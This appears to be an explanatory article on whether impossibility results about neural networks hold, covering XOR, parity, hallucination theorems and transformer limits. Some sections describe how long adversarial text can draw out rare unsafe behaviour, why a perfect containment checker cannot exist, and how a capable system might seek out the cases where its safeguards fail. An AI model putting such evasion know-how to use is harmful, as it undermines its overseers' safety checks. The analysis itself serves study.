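# How Reliable Are Claims That a Method for Changing Neural Networks Cannot Work?

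## What does it mean to say that a method for neural networks cannot work?

Neural networks are the computer programs behind chatbots, image generators and machine translation. Since the 1960s, researchers have published claims that some way of building, training, correcting or controlling these programs cannot work, or cannot work on its own. Some are mathematical theorems, but many more rest on an informal argument or a failed experiment. To judge such a claim, a reader needs a rough idea of how the networks operate and of what "cannot" means in that case.

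### Networks, training and interventions

A neural network consists of small computing units. In the standard description (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*), a unit multiplies each input number by a *weight*, adds the products and another number, the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its output. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A layer between the input and the final output is a *hidden layer*. The weights and biases determine what the network computes, and a large language model (a network that produces text) has billions of them.

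Training is the search for good weights. Developers pick a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and then lower the loss step by step. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. At each step, the program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly that way. The size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. Gradient descent can stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point of the landscape.

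Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It often starts from a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The network produces an output, a person or a program rates it, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely.

An *intervention* is anything people do to a neural network to change or control what it does. Examples include training, fine-tuning, choosing a new architecture (the arrangement of the units), editing particular weights, steering the network's internal signals while it runs, and rewording the prompt. An *impossibility claim* is a claim that no method of a stated kind can reach a stated goal, for example "no amount of fine-tuning can make a chatbot safe." An *insufficiency claim* is a claim that a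 particular method, used alone, does not reach a stated goal, for example "fine-tuning alone does not make chatbots safe." A *negative result* is a proof or experiment offered as evidence that something does not or cannot work.

### What "cannot" leaves unsaid

Claims of this kind often leave out the words "some", "every" and "usually", and their meaning depends on where those words belong. Take the statement that fine-tuning cannot stop a language model from giving out the recipe for a poison. It has at least four readings:

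- For every fine-tuned model there is some prompt that produces the recipe.
- There is one prompt that produces the recipe from every fine-tuned model.
- Fine-tuned models usually give the recipe to people who ask for it.
- The model that one team fine-tuned gave the recipe.

A proof that every model has some bad prompt would rule out a guarantee of safety. It would not show how often users come across such a prompt, which could be daily or once in a million years, so it would give no reason to think that fine-tuned models usually comply. It also would not show that a single prompt works on every model, since each model might have a different weak spot. A report about one team's model does not yet show that other models behave the same way.

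The *scope* of a claim is the set of models, tasks, resources and standards of success to which it applies. Many theorems concern the *worst case*, the hardest input a method could face, rather than the inputs it usually faces. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of results and found that some did not apply widely because they were too specific or relied on implicit assumptions. Their table marks which results have proofs, often with a condition. For example, a theorem about unambiguous communication holds "under strict assumptions". The survey lists as unproved the claim that people cannot explain the decisions of AI systems. That claim equates an explanation with a proof, but few people who ask for an explanation want a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results derived from the classical limits of logic and computation rule out 100% guarantees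 of security. A system without such a guarantee can still be secure enough for its purpose.

### A theorem in full: exclusive-or

The best-known impossibility theorem about neural networks is short enough to prove here. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published it in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which is often blamed for a long decline in neural-network research. The theorem concerns exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

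A single-layer perceptron with two inputs x₁ and x₂ has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a bias b. Its output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 if not. For it to compute XOR, the three numbers would have to satisfy one inequality for each possible input:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
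| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions from the rows where XOR is 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two from the rows where XOR is 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights exist. More data, longer training or a faster computer would not change this. Neither would more perceptrons in the same layer, because each output would still come from a single unit to which the proof applies.

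The theorem is that, for every choice of weights, the perceptron gives the wrong output on at least one of the four inputs. Some choices of weights get only one wrong. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), who set out a version of this proof in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, note that the best single unit has an error rate of one quarter when all four inputs are equally likely, so the theorem does not rule out 75% accuracy.

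The way out is a second layer. Hanada gives explicit weights for three simple perceptrons:

- OR (output 1 if at least one input is 1): b = −0.5, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1
- NAND (output 1 unless both inputs are 1): b = 1.5, w₁ = −1, w₂ = −1
- AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1): b = −1.5, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1

Feed x₁ and x₂ to the NAND and OR units, and feed the outputs of those two to the AND unit. The network now computes XOR:

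| Which inputs are 1 | NAND | OR | AND of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one, x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It works because the hidden layer changes how the inputs are represented. A single unit can only divide the plane of inputs with a straight line and output 1 on one side, and no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1). The hidden layer maps (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point, and a straight line can then separate that point from the others, as Jurafsky and Martin explain for a similar network.

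Adding a second layer avoids the theorem only if the units apply a threshold or other nonlinear step. Hanada shows that if they only pass on their weighted sums, two layers reduce algebraically to one, and the theorem applies again. A single perceptron can also compute XOR, with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5, if it receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input. The theorem's scope therefore depends on the form of the input as well as the number of layers.

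### Representation, data and training

The XOR theorem is about representation, meaning whether any setting of the weights gives the desired behaviour. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out that informal discussion often confuses this with whether the available data are sufficient to learn the behaviour, and with whether training will find the right weights in a reasonable time. A network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

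Training can fail because of the data, even for XOR. Suppose the training examples include every row of the table except the one where both inputs are 1. XOR and OR agree on the remaining rows. The two-layer network can represent either function, but those examples don't show which one its users want, whatever the training method.

For larger problems, learning theory gives bounds on how many examples are enough, and these are easy to mistake for impossibility claims. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar roughly calculate that a network with 10,000 weights needs about 32 million labelled examples before the classical theory guarantees that its error rate on new cases is within five percentage points of its error rate on the training examples. With fewer examples, the theory no longer guarantees this, but the network may still do well. Large networks often have, and the classical theory did not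 explain why.

Experiments can show whether training finds a solution, just as proofs can. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden units on XOR, each from different random starting weights. Two hidden units are enough to represent the function perfectly, yet only 49.1% of the networks learned to classify all four inputs correctly. With ten hidden units, 98.5% did. Frankle and Carbin then cut trained ten-unit networks down to two hidden units, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained the networks again. This time 82.4% succeeded. These networks had the same architecture as the original two-unit networks, so the difference must lie in the starting weights.

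Researchers can write some programs directly into a network's weights, which proves that good weights exist, but ordinary training fails to find them, even for fairly simple problems. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls this mismatch an expressivity-trainability gap.

Theorists have proved such a gap for parity, which extends XOR to many inputs by outputting 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some chosen subset are 1. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modest network can represent any parity function exactly, but that gradient descent, in its standard mathematical model, cannot learn an unknown one in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. A lack of data does not explain this failure, because solving a system of linear equations almost always recovers the subset from slightly more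 noise-free random examples than there are inputs.

Even this result depends on restrictions on training. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) proved failures of this type for training that has limited memory per example or enough randomness. They argued that some such restriction is necessary, because exact gradient descent from carefully chosen starting weights can learn parities. Furman and colleagues add that the tasks people actually set must have some property that parity lacks, since training usually goes well. So although the theorem is sound, it is a poor guide to the average task.

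### Kinds of support, and what would overturn them

A theorem can be false only if its proof contains an error. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step, can rule out such errors, and Furman and colleagues used one called Lean to verify their two main theorems. But a proof assistant cannot check whether the assumptions describe the networks that people build. Most theorems that lose their importance do so because their assumptions don't fit those networks, even though their proofs are correct.

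A *conditional result* is a theorem that holds only if some unproved hypothesis is true. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. NP-complete problems are the hardest in a large class called NP, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. The conclusion that no fast method exists for this problem depends on the unproved hypothesis that P does not equal NP. If that hypothesis were false, this conclusion would be false too, since the two are equivalent. More often, the hypothesis is stronger than the conclusion needs, so refuting it would leave open whether the conclusion is true. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that Blum and Rivest's result concerns the worst case and does not imply that every practical training problem is hard.

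An informal argument is made in words, from premises that seem plausible. It fails if even one premise is false or missing. Such a flaw does not show that the conclusion is false, but anyone who accepts the conclusion then needs another reason to believe it.

Experiments are the most common support for such claims and the easiest to overturn. A critic may find a fault in the test, or a later team may succeed at the same task under the same conditions by trying harder.

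The claim that a method cannot work is universal, so a single experimental success refutes it, provided that the success falls within the claim's scope (the two-layer network is no counterexample to a theorem about one layer). A failed attempt does not prove the claim, because the next attempt might differ in whatever mattered. It is easier to establish that a method does not always work, since one genuine failure is enough.

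XOR again shows that a failed attempt may mean little. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained the smallest two-layer network for the task, which has nine weights and biases. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss stayed near 0.25 for tens of thousands of passes through the data and began to fall towards zero only after about 70,000. A researcher who stopped at 50,000 would have recorded a failure. Small differences in procedure can also affect how often training fails. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams reported in 1986 that about two of their hundreds of XOR training runs got stuck. In *XOR*, a 2026 rerun of that experiment, 5 of 30 runs got stuck, almost certainly because the rerun left out a step in which the original team nudged a stuck network's weights and continued training.

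Failures are stronger evidence when a theory predicts them. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) derives an exact condition for which tasks a network can represent, for one special family of networks, and compares it with 585 training runs. All 510 runs that the theory predicted would fail did fail. Of the 75 that it predicted could succeed, 74 did, and the last succeeded after longer training. That run's initial failure looked like the other 510, and only the theory gave a reason to try again.

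### Five fates of a claim

Five things can happen to a negative claim over time. Suppose a team announces that fine-tuning cannot teach any network with fewer than a billion weights to multiply three-digit numbers.

| Fate | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Someone shows the claim to be false | With twice as many examples, even tiny networks learn to multiply. |
| Narrowed | The claim is true only in a smaller scope | Networks with over 100 million weights learn to multiply, and smaller ones never do. |
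| Unsupported | The claim loses its evidence | The team's answer key was wrong, and nobody has repeated the test. |
| Bypassed | The claim is true, but another route reaches the goal | Fine-tuning still fails, so developers connect the network to a calculator. |
| Upheld | Further work confirms the claim | Other teams fail with more data and longer training, and a proof explains why. |

The boundaries between these verdicts are not perfectly sharp. A narrowed claim is false as first worded, but it gets a separate label because part of it is still true and worth knowing. An unsupported claim may later turn out to be true. The verdict also depends on which version of a claim is being judged. Minsky and Papert's theorem about single-layer perceptrons is upheld, though two-layer networks bypass it. The looser claim that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or is refuted by the nine weights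 and biases given above.

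## Do proofs about hallucination and alignment show that safety methods must fail?

The exclusive-or theorem covers one small kind of network. Other theorems cover every possible language model, or every program that might check or control an AI system. People often cite these broader theorems as proof that chatbots will always make things up, or that advanced AI cannot be made safe. Most of the proofs are correct. They show that no method succeeds in every conceivable case, but they don't show how often a method fails.

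### The diagonal argument

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that hallucinations are unavoidable under a formal definition. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that eventually returns an output for any input text. Under their definition, every question has one correct answer, and any other output is a hallucination. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture, training data or prompts.

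The method is diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It can be followed on three models and three questions whose answers are whole numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer | **4** | 2 | 4 |
| Model B's answer | 5 | **1** | 4 |
| Model C's answer | 5 | 2 | **3** |
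| Truth, first version | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth, second version | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The first version of the truth adds 1 to each number on the diagonal (in bold). Model A is then wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3, although each model gets the other two right. The same procedure works for an infinite list of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list. All existing language models fit on such a list, and a model that changes during training gets a separate row for each stage.

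One error per model is not much, so Xu and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem. In the second version of the truth, the answer to question 1 differs from A's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from A's and B's, and the answer to question 3 differs from all three. Each true answer in the table is one more than the largest answer it must avoid. Model A is wrong on every question, B on every question from the second onwards, and C on every question from the third onwards. C also misses question 2, but only because the true answer happens to differ from C's. On an endless list of questions, each model is wrong infinitely often.

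Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restated both theorems and called hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their printed proof of the second theorem has a slip. It chooses which model to contradict on question *k* by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true because the earlier proof does not have this fault.

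They also give a version based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of whatever the first predicts, which would make the prediction wrong. So a language model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it correct in every case, which Turing proved impossible.

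### What the theorem leaves open

In the table, the truth depends on the models' answers, but Paris is the capital of France whatever a model outputs. The diagonal argument shows that for any list of models, some possible set of facts would make every model on it give a wrong answer. It does not show that the actual facts do. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in the paper, since a model that fails in some formal world need not fail in the real one.

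The halting version avoids this objection, because whether a program stops does not depend on any model. But it guarantees errors only on questions about whether programs stop, and people can easily answer many of those. Xu and colleagues list other tasks on which existing models must fail, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for *n* = 100 means about 10³⁰ strings. These results don't show whether a model will invent a birthday or a legal case.

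A model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user encounters one only about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the diagonal result by constructing a single set of true answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But it also proves that, for any set of true answers and any pattern of use, some training procedure makes the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough good data.

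The procedure in their proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty output for any other question. For this to work, all the training answers must be right, the training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions, and there must be an enormous number of them. Even with only 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the procedure, and they show that under such weak assumptions no other procedure would need much less data in the worst case. So their theorem is not evidence that real models can reach a low error rate. It does show that when a model hallucinates too much, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain it.

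A model may also decline to answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one that never answers never hallucinates. They also acknowledge that their theorem for single models does not apply to a model that can look things up in an outside source. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) worked out what remains of the impossibility when a model may abstain. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, whatever it does with the rest. (A program that searches through all possible proofs gets both groups right, but runs forever on the statements that are neither.) A system that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

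The impossibility result therefore amounts to a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions. Even this trade-off disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can decide whether any statement is true. Imamura points out that the result concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

### Expected and measured error rates

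A different theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), does predict a rate. It applies to calibrated models, which roughly means that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Such a model must hallucinate at some minimum rate on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, describes this minimum as roughly the probability of the facts missing from the training data.

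Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". Their proof uses the fact that a base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can sort valid statements from invalid ones by calling the more probable ones valid. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting an even mixture of the two. If a person never appears in the training text, the model can only guess which birthdays are valid for them. Its sorting error rate is then near one half, so nearly every birthday it produces for such people will be false. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

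This result is much more informative than the diagonal argument, but it applies to base models that imitate their training text well. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but imitates that text very poorly. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage abstaining because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

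Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a test of factual questions that does penalise wrong guesses, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include partial answers and abstentions. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then the most accurate model on the test, the published scores imply a rate of about 69%.

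These scores show the trade-off between errors and coverage. The test's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. None of these figures measures how often the models are wrong in ordinary use, where most questions are easier.

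Hallucination rates can also fall without any loss of knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The share of questions answered correctly rose by four percentage points between the two models. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). All these models are computable, so the diagonal theorem applies equally to each of them and cannot explain why one guesses so much more than another, or why the rates have changed.

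### Five kinds of impossibility result

Theorems about AI safety rest on several different obstacles, and it helps to know which one is at work. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results in their survey into five kinds:

| Kind | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No program or formal system can settle every question of some type. | The halting problem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations, so more data does not help. | Recovering the hidden state of a system when two states give identical outputs |
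| Induction | Limited experience fits many possible rules. | The "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Several goals cannot all be fully met together. | Arrow's theorem on voting rules, or theorems on fairness |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory. | Fitting a three-unit threshold network to examples |

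The kind of obstacle suggests what might help. More data can ease a problem of induction, but it can't resolve indistinguishability. That requires a new type of observation or an extra assumption. Faster computers can help with intractable problems of moderate size, but they will never solve the halting problem.

The survey marks two AI safety results as proved: that a superintelligence cannot be contained (deduction) and that there are limits to working out preferences from behaviour (indistinguishability). But it describes the proof of the broader claim that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

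### Containment and the halting problem

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published the containment argument in 2021 in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They imagine a checking program that must decide, given any program and its input, whether running that program would harm people. The checker must always finish and never be wrong. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so the checker must work for all of them.

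The main step takes any program and adds an instruction at the end to do something harmful. If the original program is harmless, the combined program causes harm exactly when the original one stops. A perfect checker for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The proof is sound, and it rules out a checker that correctly sorts all programs into harmful and harmless. It has little to do with superintelligence, because the same argument applies to a checker for phone apps, and phones are still reasonably safe to use. A cautious checker can block every program that it cannot show to be harmless. By Turing's theorem, it will also block some harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. Engineers can also, without predicting what a program will do, limit how long it runs and what it can access.

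These replies do not show that people could contain a superintelligence. A cautious checker needs a formal definition of harm, which nobody has, and it might have to block nearly everything useful. A system whose answers people read can also affect the world through those people. These practical problems are serious, but they do not come from the halting problem. The proof shows that no perfect checker exists, but it does not support the claim in the paper's title.

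### Behaviours that training makes unlikely

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Yotam Wolf and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They describe a language model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training lowers the weight of the bad component, but not to zero. For their theorem, they also assume that the two components produce detectably different text and that the bad one keeps behaving badly as a conversation goes on.

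The proof then uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The text a model has already received is evidence about which component fits the conversation. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of some text is twice as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad component, and after 20 sentences the two are about equally likely. Under the theorem, a text with this effect exists for any starting weight above zero. Reducing the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the necessary length from about 10 sentences to about 20.

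This is a good reason not to treat a low failure rate on ordinary prompts as a guarantee against a determined opponent. In the mixture model, training that only lowers a component's weight increases protection slowly, even though the measured rate of bad behaviour can be very low.

Real models may not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. The assumption that a behaviour has some probability above zero is very weak, because language models commonly give every possible text a positive probability. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about hallucination, and add that hallucinations will be rare if the probability is small enough. The strong conclusion therefore comes from the mixture assumption. Training may change how a model responds to suspicious text, for instance by making refusals more likely, and the bad component would then no longer behave as the theorem requires. The theorem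 also covers only the model, not a separate program that checks inputs and outputs or a limit on the length of a conversation. It holds for one kind of model with no other protection, but developers have ways to avoid those conditions.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

An AI system meant to do what people want must first find out what they want. One proposal is to infer their preferences from what they do, but people make mistakes, so their actions do not always reveal their aims. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

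They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions. For example, a man who eats chocolate every evening may love chocolate and choose sensibly, hate it and always choose the worst option, or want nothing at all and act from pure habit. All three explanations predict the same actions, so no amount of observation can show which is correct.

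Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. Any correct explanation, when run, reproduces the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each absurd explanation needs only that program plus a short fixed addition, such as "he wants to do whatever he does", so it is at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest explanation. A realistic explanation would say that the man enjoys chocolate, wishes he ate less and gives in when he is tired. It has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, which may well make it longer than the absurd ones.

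The theorem shows that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences just by finding the simplest explanation of their actions, even after seeing everything the person would ever do. Asking people what they want does not solve this problem, because speaking is also behaviour and the observer would need a reason to think that people's statements reflect their wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the best answer themselves, which is to add assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. They take regret as a sign that an action was a mistake, and they assume that a friend chooses better when rested than when exhausted. Enough of these assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. A designer still has to choose the assumptions, and a wrong choice could mislead a system however much data it collects. The proof also shows only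 that the difference in length has a fixed limit, not that it is small. So the theorem holds within its narrow scope. It means that developers have to find suitable assumptions, but it does not show that finding them is impossible.

### How much depends on demanding zero error

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further than any of these theorems. It combines five arguments, from geometry, computational complexity, statistics, information theory and the dynamics of training, to claim that nobody can make highly capable AI safe through machine learning. It also claims that the barriers remain when some error is acceptable, but its proofs mostly do not support this second claim.

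The complexity argument starts from a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and nobody knows a fast way to decide that for every formula. Yao extends the result to tolerances above zero, but only those below one input in 2ᵐ. These tolerances still allow no failures, because a system that fails at all must fail on at least one input.

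If failure on up to 1% of inputs is acceptable, the check becomes easy, because we can test the system on 300 inputs chosen at random. A system that fails on 1% or more of inputs would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, however large *m* is.

Yao's geometric argument is that the share of possible weight settings that make a network safe is exactly zero. The proof relies on a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and on the claim that a tiny change can always push the margin below the required level. But if the margin starts above that level, continuity implies that every small enough change leaves it above. Yao's own experiment also conflicts with a share of zero, since 186 of 50,000 randomly generated simple systems (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Even a very small share would not show that training cannot find a safe setting, because developers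 do not pick weights at random.

Another proof counts functions. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, which allow 65,536 possible functions. Yao assumes that only one of those functions is safe. If safety required a specific output for three of the 16 combinations, one function in eight would be safe.

Yao also claims, using a diagonal argument, that no list of alignment techniques can fix every system. Yao constructs a system that does the opposite of what each technique would produce. But a technique could replace any system with a program that always gives the same harmless output, and this would work on every system, including the constructed one. The result would be safe but useless, like a chatbot that only says "I don't know". A correct theorem would have to require that the technique preserve the system's usefulness.

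Yao has a reasonable argument for caring about the worst case. A capable system with bad aims, or a person, might search for the rare situations in which the system's safeguards fail, so random tests would greatly understate the danger. Even a very low failure rate can be too high if a system acts often enough. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would fail about every 11.6 days. Confirming a rate that low with the random tests described above would take about three billion trials without a failure.

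These points concern how low the failure rate must be and who is looking for failures. Settling them requires estimates of the stakes, the number of decisions and the skill of an opponent, and the hardness proof provides none of these. The proof also concerns a checker that must handle any system it is given. Developers can instead build a system that is easier to check. Yao lists this option, which limits what the system can do.

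## What becomes of limits on transformers when their assumptions change?

Theorists have proved two kinds of limit on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. The first limits what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, but models can exceed this limit by writing out intermediate steps. The second limits speed. Several papers proved that attention, the transformer's central operation, takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, assuming a well-known hypothesis about logic puzzles was true. In October 2026 that hypothesis turned out to be false.

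### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. In attention, the network computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To compare token *i* with token *j*, it takes the inner product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. This gives a score. The network then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

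output for token *i* = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

With only two tokens to attend to, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 88% and 12%.

A text of *n* tokens has *n* queries and *n* keys, so there are *n*² scores. Computing each score takes *d* multiplications, where *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, so the standard method takes time proportional to *n*²*d*. A thousand tokens need a million scores, and 100,000 tokens need ten billion. Chatbots usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which nearly halves the count, but doubling the length of the text still roughly quadruples the work. The queries, keys and values together contain only about 3*nd* numbers, so a much faster method is not obviously impossible.

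### Parity in a single pass

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) for inputs of every length if it uses *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the single highest-scoring token. Steifer (2026) summarises the reason in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can simulate such a transformer using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. But the number of gates that fixed-depth circuits need to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial.

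Parity is also hard because ordinary attention averages over many tokens. If attention weights 1,000 bits equally, changing one bit moves the average by only a thousandth but always changes the parity. The network must distinguish 500 ones from 501, and its ability to do so depends on how precisely it stores numbers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that fixed-depth circuits can still simulate the transformer if the circuits also have gates that count their inputs. Such gates make parity easy to compute, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem does rule out harder tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations, but only if some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, which has not been proved.

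Steifer notes that theorists have since constructed fixed-depth transformers with ordinary attention that compute parity. These work if the signals that encode each token's position grow fast enough along the sequence. The claim that transformers cannot compute parity is therefore false without a condition, such as hard attention or a fixed number of bits per stored number.

### Writing out the steps

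Even where the condition holds, the theorem concerns a model that must answer at once. Suppose instead that the model may write down the parity so far after each bit of the string 101101:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To write each digit in the bottom row, the model needs only the digit before it and the next bit of the string. It outputs the exclusive-or of the two, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. Each digit it writes becomes part of its input, and the whole network runs again to produce the next one. The network runs once per bit, so the number of layers applied in sequence grows with the input even though the network stays the same.

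The theorem about a single pass still holds, but it does not show that a chatbot cannot tell odd from even. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer that writes out polynomially many intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though training might not find the right weights.

Steifer proved that attention-only models with fixed depth and fixed precision can compute parity only if the text they write before the answer grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. This is because a fixed-depth circuit can test every possible intermediate text in parallel. If short texts were enough, there would be few to test, and the circuit would compute parity with fewer gates than parity needs.

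A different architecture can avoid the written steps. A *recurrent* layer reads tokens one at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, so it can keep track of the parity in one pass. But it is bad at recalling details. Steifer considers a task in which the model reads *n* bits and then a position, and must combine the parity of the string with the bit at that position. A purely recurrent model needs at least *n* − 1 bits of memory for this, however much it writes afterwards, because it must store almost the whole string before it reads the position. A model with one recurrent layer and two attention layers solves the task with no written steps. Some recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next, mix the two kinds of layer.

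### From logic puzzles to attention

Nobody knows how to prove outright that attention takes quadratic time, so theorists prove that a fast method for attention would give a fast method for another problem that seems hard.

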